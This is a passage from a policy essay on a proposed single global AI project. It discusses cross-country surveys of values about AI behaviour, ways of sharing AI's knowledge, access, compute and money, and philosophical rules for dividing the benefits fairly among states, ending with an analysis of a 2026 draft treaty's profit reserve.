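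The same participants also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 requests, in *CoVal*. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the AI to leave out moral and religious comment, some wanted it to explain the Islamic context, and others wanted it to point out the drawbacks for women.

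Hitzig and colleagues also made a "core" set, with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each request. They warn that this set often reflects the dominant views among the participants. In one case, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the AI should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, and it is hard to see how an answer could do both.

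The second criterion would also have done badly in much of the world. In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked people in 34 countries whether society should accept homosexuality. In Sweden 94 per cent said yes, compared with 9 per cent in Indonesia and 7 per cent in Nigeria.

Even detailed criteria predicted individual choices poorly. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

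### Disagreement within countries

On everyday questions, people's values seem to depend little on their country, despite the gap between Sweden and Nigeria. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 ordinary requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each.

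For most of the requests, the researchers used AI to generate three of the answers and selected them to differ along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. In all five countries, most people's average preferences were near the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of these values. For example, each country had many people who preferred religious answers and many who preferred secular ones.

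Some of that spread is probably chance, because each participant saw only about seven requests on each dimension if the two were equally common. If everyone picked at random among a traditional answer (scored 0), a balanced one (0.5) and a secular one (1), about a quarter would still average below 0.3 or above 0.7. The study is therefore better evidence that every country contains a mixture than of exactly how wide the mixture is.

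AI models varied far less than people did. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models, whose answers in English were almost all secular and in favour of personal autonomy. Only 41 per cent of people had scores in the range that the models covered. This also affects surveys and training, because the answers people choose between usually come from such models. A religious person who sees four secular answers to a question about grief can only pick the one she dislikes least. Zhang and colleagues found this problem even in PRISM, so standard training methods couldn't learn these differences in values from it. Asking a single model for four answers with diverse values worked much better, and the team used this method to collect about 233,000 new comparisons from the same five countries.

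People also differ within countries over AI itself. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyses provisional World Values Survey data on whether 40,960 people in 24 countries think AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of their answers overall and one of the leading predictors in every country. The study also grouped people with similar values and circumstances, and most of the disagreement was within these groups. In the United States, a 2026 survey by Anthropic found that opinions on most questions about AI didn't divide heavily by party, region or education.

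### What people agree on

People in different countries agree most on how an AI should behave and who should control it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people compared ways of regulating AI. They generally put safety before innovation, and preferred public rules to company self-regulation and international rules to national ones. The strength of these preferences varied by country and by what the AI was for. The preference for international rules is encouraging for a global project, though people can want such rules without wanting a single developer.

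Since 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project has run regular online discussions called Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions and vote on one another's answers. Its *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In the sixth round, about eight in ten participants wanted an AI that asks permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medicine, even if this makes it slower. The group's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that participants in Asia had more trust in AI companies and less in government, while those in Europe leaned the other way. A global AI project run by governments might therefore start with more goodwill in Europe than in Asia.

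The eighth round, in 2026, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about sharing the wealth that AI creates. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 46 per cent thought people should share in it because AI is built on shared human knowledge, while 32 per cent saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. Compensation led by 41 per cent to 39 in Europe and was well ahead in the Middle East and North Africa, at 50 per cent. Asked who should run a global fund, 69 per cent wanted a large representative council once the fund had reached global scale. For choosing the council's members, 48 per cent preferred expertise, 34 per cent elections and only 11 per cent appointment by governments, which is how a treaty organisation would normally fill its board.

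The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* lists Meta and the British and American AI safety institutes among the organisations that used the dialogues, partly to decide what to test models for. This is some influence, but *Democracy and AI* doesn't name a model that behaved differently as a result.

The largest of these studies has more to do with users' hopes and worries about AI than with moral values. In December 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common hope, at 19 per cent, was to do better work. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27 per cent), jobs and the economy (22 per cent), and loss of human autonomy (22 per cent). Users usually had both hopes and worries, so they did not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of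 AI.

### What such answers can justify

Most of these samples overrepresent people who already use AI. About a quarter of the world's population is offline, but 98 per cent of participants in the eighth Global Dialogue encountered AI at least weekly, and 67 per cent were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and warns that the results are not nationally representative. A farmer in Niger without internet access would also live under the project's AI, but had almost no chance of being in the sample.

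The wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. In September 2026, Gallup and Pew each published a survey of 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of Gallup's countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Pew asked about AI's effects on the economy, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality. Both findings can be right, since someone may enjoy using a chatbot and still expect AI to put people out of work.

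In the eighth Global Dialogue, 57 per cent of participants said they would want free public services for their community if AI automated many jobs, and only 10 per cent chose cash. But when asked about a global AI fund, 67 per cent wanted it to send cash straight to people, and only 9 per cent wanted it to pay for government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. A treaty drafter who saw only one of these questions could claim public support for either services or cash, depending on which question it was.

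People may also want something for themselves that they wouldn't accept as a rule for everyone. A campaign volunteer might like an AI that writes a different leaflet for each voter, but object if every party and foreign government had one. OpenAI's participants judged answers one at a time, without considering such effects. OpenAI rejected tailored political content, citing the risk of mass political targeting as one reason. That was probably the right decision, but OpenAI based it on its own judgement rather than the public's.

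Averages can hide a minority's strong objections. In the full CoVal set, a criterion's score depends on its average rating. If 90 people rate a criterion +2 and ten rate it −10, the average is +0.8, so the criterion still counts as something the AI should do. The ten might be the only people it affects. Majorities can deny people their rights in this way, and a larger or more representative survey would only measure the majority's view more accurately.

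### One specification or several

People in many countries want an AI that is honest about uncertainty, asks before it does anything risky and leaves humans in control. They disagree much more about politics, sex and religion. The measured disagreement doesn't make a shared specification unworkable, but it suggests keeping the specification short. A common core with local variation fits this pattern, though the variation need not follow national borders.

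Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another, equally large, want religious comfort when they ask an AI about grief. A single default for both countries would suit half of the people, and a separate default for each would suit 60 per cent. Letting each person choose would suit everyone. If people disagree mostly within countries, national versions of the AI would suit only a few more people than a single default, while individual choice would suit many more.

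Attitudes to homosexuality differ widely between Sweden and Indonesia. If the two countries had equal populations, a single AI default on the subject would suit about half of their people, while separate national defaults would suit more than 92 per cent. But the people national defaults fail would include many gay Indonesians, who have the most at stake.

Letting people choose their own AI settings would help a gay adult in Jakarta, but it would do less for a gay 14-year-old whose parents or school choose for him. If he asks the AI whether something is wrong with him, the project has to decide how the AI should respond, and the answer most Indonesians would want could still be unfair to him.

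## What there is to share: knowledge, access, computing power and money

Governments that joined a single global project would give up the right to build advanced AI and would expect something in return. A cancer drug, a data centre and a yearly payment would all be benefits, but the project couldn't distribute them in the same way. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social gains. This can mean sharing the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI earns.

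The resources to share are chips, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods, and each is of limited use without the others. A ministry with ten thousand chips and no engineers can't do much, and engineers often move abroad. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there. A single global project would ban its members from using shared resources to train frontier models, but they could still build smaller ones, for example for a local language.

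People can access a finished system through an app, through a connection to the developer's servers, or by downloading the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can refuse a request or cut off a user, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Money could come from taxes, from a public fund that owned shares in AI companies, or from the companies themselves. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is 1 per cent of that, and a single project makes $3 trillion in profit in a year. If it gave away half its profit above the threshold, it would share $900 billion, or about $110 for every person alive. That is more than a month's income for someone living on $3 a day. A government could spend its share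 on AI, roads or schools, but it couldn't buy access to the project's system unless the project agreed to sell it.

A project could also share scientific results and offer assurances about security. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might share some benefits with rival states to reassure them that their basic interests were safe. A project might similarly promise Russia and China that it would never use its AI to disable their nuclear weapons.

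Advanced AI and robots might also give value to resources that nobody can use today. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and some asteroids are rich in metals. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but lawyers disagree about whether companies may own what they mine there. States might find it easier to agree on shares now, while none of them has anything to give up, than after one of them has started using these resources.

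### What can be copied and what can't

Knowledge, access, computing power and money differ in how much one country's use leaves for others, how easily the project could withhold them, how dangerous they are, and how dependent they make the recipient.

| Benefit | Does use by one country leave less for others? | Can the project withhold it? | Is it dangerous in the wrong hands? | Does the receiver become dependent? |
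| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific results | No | Only until it publishes them | Sometimes | Very little |
| Use of a model on the project's servers | Yes, when chips are scarce | Yes, at any time | Yes, but the project can refuse requests | Heavily |
| A downloaded model | No, though running it takes chips | Only before release | Yes, and nobody can recall it | Little |
| Chips | Yes | Only before delivery | Yes, in large numbers | For replacements |
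| Training methods and data | No | Only before release | Yes | Little |
| Money | Yes | Yes, before each payment | Rarely | If the budget relies on it |
| A promise not to attack | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resources in space | Yes | Yes, if it controls the transport | Sometimes | For transport |

Hausenloy and colleagues claim that MAGIC could share its discoveries at almost no extra cost. This is true of a drug formula, since a project that sends one to Brazil can send the same one to Kenya for nothing. But Kenya would still need factories to make the drug, and a drug that is cheap to make can still be sold at a high price. In 2013 Gilead launched the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in the United States at $84,000 a course, while researchers at the University of Liverpool estimated that a course cost around $100 to make. A project could avoid such prices by giving up its patent income, but some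 members might be counting on that income.

Computing power has to be divided among countries, because a chip working for Brazil can't work for Kenya at the same time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or about one for every 480 people. Capacity has more than tripled each year since 2022, but demand has also grown.

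A model's files cost almost nothing to copy, but every answer the model gives takes computing power. If the project promised all its members free use of its best model, it would in effect be promising them computing power, and at busy times it would have to decide whose requests came first.

Some knowledge is easy to copy but unsafe to publish, and this can include safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model, which MAGIC might develop because smaller models are easier to control. Somebody could apply the same method to the largest models and make them far more capable.

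### Three motives that can conflict

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for sharing into three groups. The first is economic growth and better lives in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values, without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A leading state may share AI to win allies, sell its products, or persuade others to follow safety rules.

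Suppose the project has $100 million a year to spend on Zambia. Someone who cared only about growth might spend it on cheap AI advice for nurses and farmers, or hand out cash. Someone who cared about self-determination would want Zambia to depend less on the project, and would train Zambian engineers and pay for local computers even if the resulting AI was worse for years. A diplomat trying to protect the ban would want Zambia to stay dependent, and would prefer to offer access through the project's own servers because the project could cut off that access if Zambia broke the rules.

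The diplomat might choose Malaysia over Zambia. Malaysia is much richer, but it packages and tests a large share of the world's chips, so its help would matter more in enforcing the ban. A project that shared benefits mainly to protect itself would tend to favour countries that could harm it, which the poorest countries usually can't.

The motives sometimes overlap. An AI system that spots a disease outbreak early in Zambia protects Zambians and people in other countries. The United States shares satellite tracking data even with China, because a collision would threaten both countries' satellites. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk projects, such as internet connections and AI tools for health or farming.

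### Whether markets would spread the gains anyway

Planned sharing would be redundant if AI's gains reached everyone through ordinary trade. The best evidence that they might is the falling price of AI. Epoch AI, a research group, has tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. For example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer one did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

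Falling prices make a large difference to poor users. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model through its developer's servers cost about $18 a month, or 17 per cent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. If prices fell 13-fold a year for two years, the same performance would cost about 11 cents, or 0.1 per cent. Free models help too. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier.

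Poorer countries may be able to gain a great deal from AI without access to the most advanced systems. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that AI could make 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7 per cent in rich countries. It also estimates that 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in rich ones. These estimates concern generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots. More capable AI could do more damage to countries whose main advantage in trade is cheap labour.

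Data on who uses AI are less encouraging. Microsoft uses data from its own products to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product in a given period. The figures below come from its reports *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North is roughly the world's richer countries, and the Global South is the rest.

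| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has hardly changed, so use has been growing at about the same proportional rate in the North and the South. Prices fell sharply over this period without helping the South catch up. The figures also count someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who uses it all day.

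For many people, a lack of electricity or internet access is now a bigger obstacle to using AI than price, and cheaper models do not remove it. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that about 900 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa are offline. The region has 18 per cent of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, so its capacity per person is about a thirtieth of the world average.

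Ownership of computing power is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These American companies rent out much of what they own, so a business in Nairobi can use their machines, but the companies keep the profits and can refuse customers.

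The price of a given level of AI performance falls over time, but the best models keep improving. Using a model that is a year behind hardly matters to a farmer who wants advice about pests, but it could ruin a call centre in Manila if a competitor abroad had the newest one.

The main problem with the redundancy objection is that it depends on competition, which a single global project would end. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of AI performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible explanation they give is that a company can charge extra for a new ability only until its rivals catch up. A project without rivals could keep charging extra. It would also end the supply of new open models at the frontier. The share of notable new models that are open has already been declining since 2020, according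 to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Markets may spread much of today's AI without help, but a project that replaced the market would have to make its own plans for sharing.

### Whether anyone would pay

A harder objection is that those who would have to pay have little reason to do so. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 countries gave more than that. AI companies have their own uses for the money. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that any excess would go to a non-profit, but it later dropped the cap.

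A company can sometimes increase its profit by charging less for AI in poorer countries. Suppose an AI service costs $2 a month per user to run, and a million people in a poor country would pay $20 for it, while ten million would pay $5. The company would make a monthly profit of $18 million at the higher price and $30 million at the lower one. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, no leading AI developer charged less in poorer countries, partly because customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper, more limited plan in India for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month.

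A single project would have an advantage over foreign aid. Its treaty could set how profits would be shared before there were any, when no member knew how much it would be giving up, and the money would not have to pass through national budgets each year. Members might still break the agreement once the sums were large.

Donors can waste their money if they share one thing without the others it depends on. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, according to the World Bank. A free AI tutor would be of little use in most of these schools. Donors could pay for power lines and internet cables first, which would also bring benefits unrelated to AI. But this is slow, and a government that had just given up the right to build advanced AI might want benefits sooner.

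### How sharing can add to the danger

Sharing can give dangerous abilities to more people. Dennis and colleagues mention a proposal for an AI bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that, from the 1950s, offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. That precedent also shows the risk, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

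Sharing technology can also lead a country to compete. Suppose winning a race to build superintelligence is worth 100 to a country, entering costs 20, and the country has a 10 per cent chance of winning. It would expect to gain 10 and spend 20, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that raises this chance to 30 per cent, the country would expect to gain 30, so it enters.

Sharing money can have the opposite effect if it is paid only to states that stay out of the race. Entering the race is now worth 10 to the state (30 minus 20), so a payment of 15 for staying out would stop it from entering. But if the state also received the 15 after racing and losing, entering would be worth 20.5 (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 15 − 20), and it would race. The same reasoning applies to a member of the project considering a secret training run.

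The project could reduce these risks by keeping control of what it shared. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a "compute bank", whose users would run their work remotely while its operators monitored that work. Such controls make sharing safer, but they also reduce recipients' self-determination by limiting what they can do for themselves.

### Withholding the strongest systems

The most useful systems are often the most dangerous ones. An AI that could design a vaccine for any virus would have to understand viruses well enough to help design a more dangerous one. If the project kept that system to itself, it would protect the public from an engineered pandemic but also deny them the vaccines.

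The case for restriction gets stronger as the number of copies grows. Suppose 100 countries each hold a copy of a dangerous model, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of letting a terrorist group obtain it. If these chances are independent, the probability that a terrorist group obtains at least one copy within ten years is 63 per cent. With a single holder, it is 1 per cent. A resulting pandemic would cross borders, and Dennis and colleagues expect such harms to be worse in poorer countries, which have fewer resources to respond.

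Delaying the use of AI for safety reasons can also lead to deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa. If the project had a system that could produce a fully effective vaccine, and spent two years checking whether the system was safe to use, more than a million people could die whom the vaccine would have saved. The people most affected by the delay would have little influence over how long the checks took.

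Structured access is a compromise in which people use a model through the developer's servers, and the developer limits what they can ask and how far they can modify it. A hospital could get help reading scans, for example, while the developer blocked questions about how to make a virus more infectious. This works less well when useful and dangerous requests look alike, as they often do in virus research.

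The project could share the results of its most dangerous systems without giving anyone else access to them. For example, Zambia could ask for a better treatment for tuberculosis, and the project's scientists would run the model, check the answer and publish the formula. Anyone could then copy the treatment, and nobody outside the project would have used the model. But Zambia would have to wait its turn for computing time, and the project would decide whether tuberculosis came before a disease more common in the countries that fund the project.

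## What counts as a fair division among states

A project with plenty to share would still need a rule for dividing the benefits among countries. Treaties often promise "equitable" shares, meaning fair shares, which may differ in size. A doctor who gave every patient on a ward the same dose would treat them equally but not equitably. Governments can all sign a promise of equitable sharing while disagreeing completely about what it means, which is probably one reason treaties use the word.

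Fairness to states can also conflict with fairness to people, as it does with votes. If Brazil and Belize each received the same sum, Belize would receive about 500 times as much per person.

### Four rules and three states

Suppose a project has three member states. State A has 900 million people with an average income of $2,000 a year, and it invested 10 units in the project. State B has 90 million people with an average income of $20,000, and it invested 30 units. State C has 10 million people with an average income of $60,000, and it invested 60 units. The project now has 100 units to divide, each worth $1 billion.

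| Rule | Units for A, B and C | Dollars per person in A, B and C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares per state | 33, 33, 33 | 37, 370, 3,333 |
| Equal shares per person | 90, 9, 1 | 100, 100, 100 |
| By contribution | 10, 30, 60 | 11, 333, 6,000 |
| By need | 99, 1, 0.04 | 110, 11, 4 |

Equal shares per state suit a treaty between governments, any of which could break the ban, whatever its size. But they give small countries more per person. If C split into two states of five million people each, each of the four members would get 25 units, and the people of the old C would have 50 units instead of 33.

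Equal shares per person treat everybody alike. They also help the poor more than they seem to, because $100 is 5 per cent of a year's income in A and less than 0.2 per cent in C. But C paid for most of the project. If the project never earns more than these 100 units, C will have put in 60 and got back 1, and it would have been foolish to join.

Sharing by contribution avoids this problem, but in this case it only gives each of the three states its money back. It also preserves existing inequality, because rich states can afford to invest more. The payment is worth 10 per cent of a year's income to people in C and about 0.6 per cent to people in A.

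The project could repay the investments first and divide only the surplus by population. If it earned 300 units, it would return 100 to the investors and have 200 left to divide. A would then receive 190 units in all, B 48 and C 62. Every state would gain, but C would profit by only 2 units on an investment of 60. It would surely ask for more, since the project might have failed.

The shares by need in the table are proportional to each state's population divided by its average income. This gives 450,000 for A, 4,500 for B and about 167 for C, so A gets 99 per cent of the total. The rule assumes that an extra dollar is worth thirty times as much to someone living on $2,000 a year as to someone living on $60,000. Many economists think that is roughly right, but some would use a smaller or larger multiple.

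National averages are a crude measure of need. Dennis and colleagues put the number of people in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million, and many of them live in countries that also have billionaires. A rule based on averages would count a rich person in a poor country as poor and a homeless person in a rich country as rich.

### Whether duties of equality stop at the border

Most people who think their own country should limit inequality don't think the world should do so to the same extent. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this is defensible. John Rawls held that inequalities within a country are fair only if they benefit its worst-off people, a rule he called the difference principle. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he refused to apply it to the world. He thought rich peoples must help any society that is too poor or disorganised to maintain decent institutions, but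 that this duty ends once the society can run its own affairs.

Rawls imagined two countries that start with the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save, while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Some decades later, the first country is twice as rich as the second. Rawls thought it would be unacceptable to tax the first country for the benefit of the second, since both had chosen freely, but a global difference principle might require such a tax indefinitely.

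This example does not fit a single AI project very well, because a country that lacked frontier AI because of a treaty ban would not have chosen leisure. Rawls also allowed that peoples would set up joint organisations, such as those for trade and banking, and said that they should correct any unjustified effects these had on who got what. His followers could therefore demand a fairer division of the project's profits without accepting a global difference principle.

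Thomas Nagel reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). A state forces its citizens to obey laws that it makes in their name, so each citizen is both subject to the system and partly responsible for it. Nagel thought that this combination entitles citizens to ask why the system gives others more than it gives them. No institution both rules everyone in the world and acts in their name, so he concluded that people owe foreigners only humanitarian help, such as relief from starvation, and respect for their basic rights.

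Charles Beitz had already argued the opposite in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that nobody deserves to be born above an oil field, so people who didn't know which country they would live in would agree to share the world's natural resources. He added that trade and investment had joined countries in a single system of cooperation, so Rawls's difference principle should apply to all of it. Rawls replied that a country's political culture matters far more than its resources. Japan has few resources and became rich, while Argentina has many and has often struggled.

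Rawls's reply may be right about oil, but it doesn't answer Beitz's argument about cooperation. An AI project would depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and text from around the world. Beitz later relied less on cooperation and more on the idea that all people have equal moral standing, whether or not they trade with one another.

Thomas Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that the governments of rich countries harm the poor by upholding international rules that foreseeably keep many people in poverty, and that they therefore owe redress and not just charity. One of these rules lets anyone who seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow in its name. Pogge proposed a fund for the poor, into which states would pay a small part of the value of the resources they use or sell. The fund would receive about 1 per cent of world output. He compared the poor's claim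 with preferred stock, which pays its owner a dividend but gives no say in running the company.

The philosopher Mathias Risse objected that the global order has probably made poor people better off than they would otherwise have been. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows how poor people would have fared under other rules. It would be easier to identify what an AI project took from a country, because the banned activity would be named in the treaty. But the country might never have built advanced AI, and the ban might have protected it from AI built elsewhere.

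The disagreement would greatly affect what the three states receive. Under Rawls's view, A could claim enough to run decent schools, courts and hospitals. If it could already do so on $2,000 per person, as some countries can, it could claim nothing further. A global difference principle would give C just enough to keep its money in the project, and nearly everything else to the poorest people, most of whom probably live in A.

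### Whether a joint monopoly would change Nagel's answer

Nagel's argument depends on the absence of a global institution that uses force and acts in everybody's name, and a single AI project might be such an institution. The project would clearly use force, since people who trained a forbidden model could go to prison, but it is less clear that it would act in everybody's name.

Under the treaty Forethought drafted in 2026, the project aims to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity". Nagel gave such claims some weight, even if they sound like rhetoric. He thought that even a colonial government ruled in its subjects' name in the relevant sense, because it claimed to serve their interests and expected them to accept its laws, not just fear them. A project that told the world to respect its ban for humanity's sake would make the same kind of claim.

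Nagel thought that bodies such as the World Trade Organization create no duty of equality, because they are bargains between governments and reach individuals only through those governments. He could have made the same argument about a single global AI project, which would also reach individuals mostly through their governments, with each parliament passing its own ban on large training runs.

Still, a project with a monopoly would be closer to a state than a trade body is. It would probably meet Nagel's condition for the people of its member states, though only for what it controls. It would then have to justify dividing its own profits 10/30/60, but it would have no duty to even out incomes from farming or tourism.

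The project would use its power against countries under embargo without claiming to act for them. Nagel said much the same about border guards who turn migrants away, and he thought that this kind of force creates no duty of equality. On his view, the project would owe less to a country it simply bullied than to one it claimed to represent. This seems a serious flaw in the theory. The philosopher A. J. Julius raised this kind of objection in 2006, pointing out that a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by dropping the pretence of ruling for his subjects' good.

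Nagel expected global justice, if it ever came, to come through unjust institutions. Powerful states would create a body that suited them, and the people under it would then demand fair treatment. A project in which the United States held 52 per cent of the votes could follow this path only if its members remained able to change it.

### Data, labour, minerals and risk

Some countries could claim a share because they helped make AI possible, even if they never invested in the project. Developers train models on text that people all over the world wrote, mostly without payment. In the survey described earlier, the most common reason for sharing AI's wealth was that AI is built on shared human knowledge.

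The claim that all countries are owed a share because AI is trained on humanity's writing is appealing, but it might not help poor countries. Roughly half of the world's websites are in English and well under 1 per cent are in Hindi, so dividing the benefits by the amount of text each country contributed would favour countries that are already rich. The claim better supports equal shares if it rests on knowledge that everyone inherited, such as algebra and writing, because no living person invented these and no country has a stronger right to them than another.

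Labour gives particular people a claim. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that an OpenAI contractor had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, work that helped to make ChatGPT less offensive. The wage was low largely because many other people would have done the job, not because the work was worth little to OpenAI, so the workers' acceptance of the wage does not fully answer their claim. That claim is against their employer and OpenAI, and paying Kenya's government would not obviously satisfy it.

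Minerals raise a similar problem. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines more tantalum than any other country, and the metal is used in capacitors on computer circuit boards. Buyers have already paid for it, but the money often did not go to the people who dug it up.

Such suppliers' contributions are hard even to define. Suppose that a project worth 100 units needs a chip owner and either of two countries that sell the same mineral. The project would lose nothing if only one country dropped out, so neither seems to contribute anything, yet it would lose everything if both did. Economists sometimes use the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. The chip owner completes the project in four of the six possible orders and each country in one, so the owner would get about 67 units and the countries about 17 each. The countries would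 probably earn much less in a market, because they would undercut each other.

A country that had contributed nothing would still have a claim if the project put its people in danger. If the project had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, expected deaths would be 90,000 in A, 9,000 in B and 1,000 in C. Paying the same compensation for each expected death would divide the money 90/9/1, the same split as equal shares per person.

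Governments often value safety by what people would pay for it, which rises with their income. If they valued a life at a hundred times average income, a life would be worth $200,000 in A, $2 million in B and $6 million in C. The compensation would be $18 billion each for A and B and $6 billion for C. A would get 43 per cent of the money while bearing 90 per cent of the expected deaths. This method can make sense when a government decides how much of its own citizens' money to spend on road safety, but it makes much less sense when one group of people endangers another.

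Existing law mostly requires compensation only after damage has occurred. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. An AI project could not compensate anyone after a catastrophe that left no survivors, so it would have to pay for the risk in advance. The project could argue that it had reduced the total risk by stopping other developers, and that outsiders therefore owed it money. Whether it had reduced the risk would depend on how dangerous those developers were.

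### The reserved tenth in the 2026 draft

MacAskill's draft treaty combines several of these rules. Investors would own shares in proportion to what they paid. Half of the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them, and the other half by population.

If all 193 UN members are in good standing, the world has 8.3 billion people, and the project pays out $1 trillion of profit a year, the half for countries is worth $50 billion, or about $259 million for each country. The half for people is also worth $50 billion, or about $6 per person.

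| Country | Population | Share of the project | Yearly payment | Payment per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1.47 billion | 0.91% | $9.1 billion | $6.20 |
| Monaco | 39,000 | 0.026% | $259 million | $6,600 |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 0.026% | $259 million | $26,000 |

Each person in Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, would get more than 4,000 times as much as each person in India. If the nine founders took nothing from the reserve, every payment would rise by 5 to 10 per cent, but the gap would stay about the same.

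The formula favours small countries and takes no account of income. Countries with fewer than about 43 million people, roughly four in five, receive more than they would under equal shares per person. Monaco does extremely well, although it is one of the richest places in the world. Dividing the whole reserve by population would nearly double India's payment to $17.7 billion.

There are reasons to keep the half that is shared equally among states. Any country could host a secret data centre, so every government's cooperation has some value. Small states also have to pay for a foreign ministry and a tax office, which cost more per person than they do in India. The generosity would also cost little, since the sixty or so smallest members of the United Nations would together receive about 1.6 per cent of the project's profit.

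However, the formula gives the wrong countries the strongest incentive to respect the ban. Tuvalu would receive roughly four times the size of its economy, but it was never likely to build superintelligence. India might be able to build it, but would receive only about 0.2 per cent of its national income. Cheap access to the project's AI would probably matter more to India than the equity.

The reserve is also small compared with what investors would get. The United States would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 for each American, in return for paying more than half the cost. The draft also promises non-members a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", but it does not define "fair". If those resources turned out to be worth more than the project, the draft would leave most of the division undecided.

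### The deep seabed

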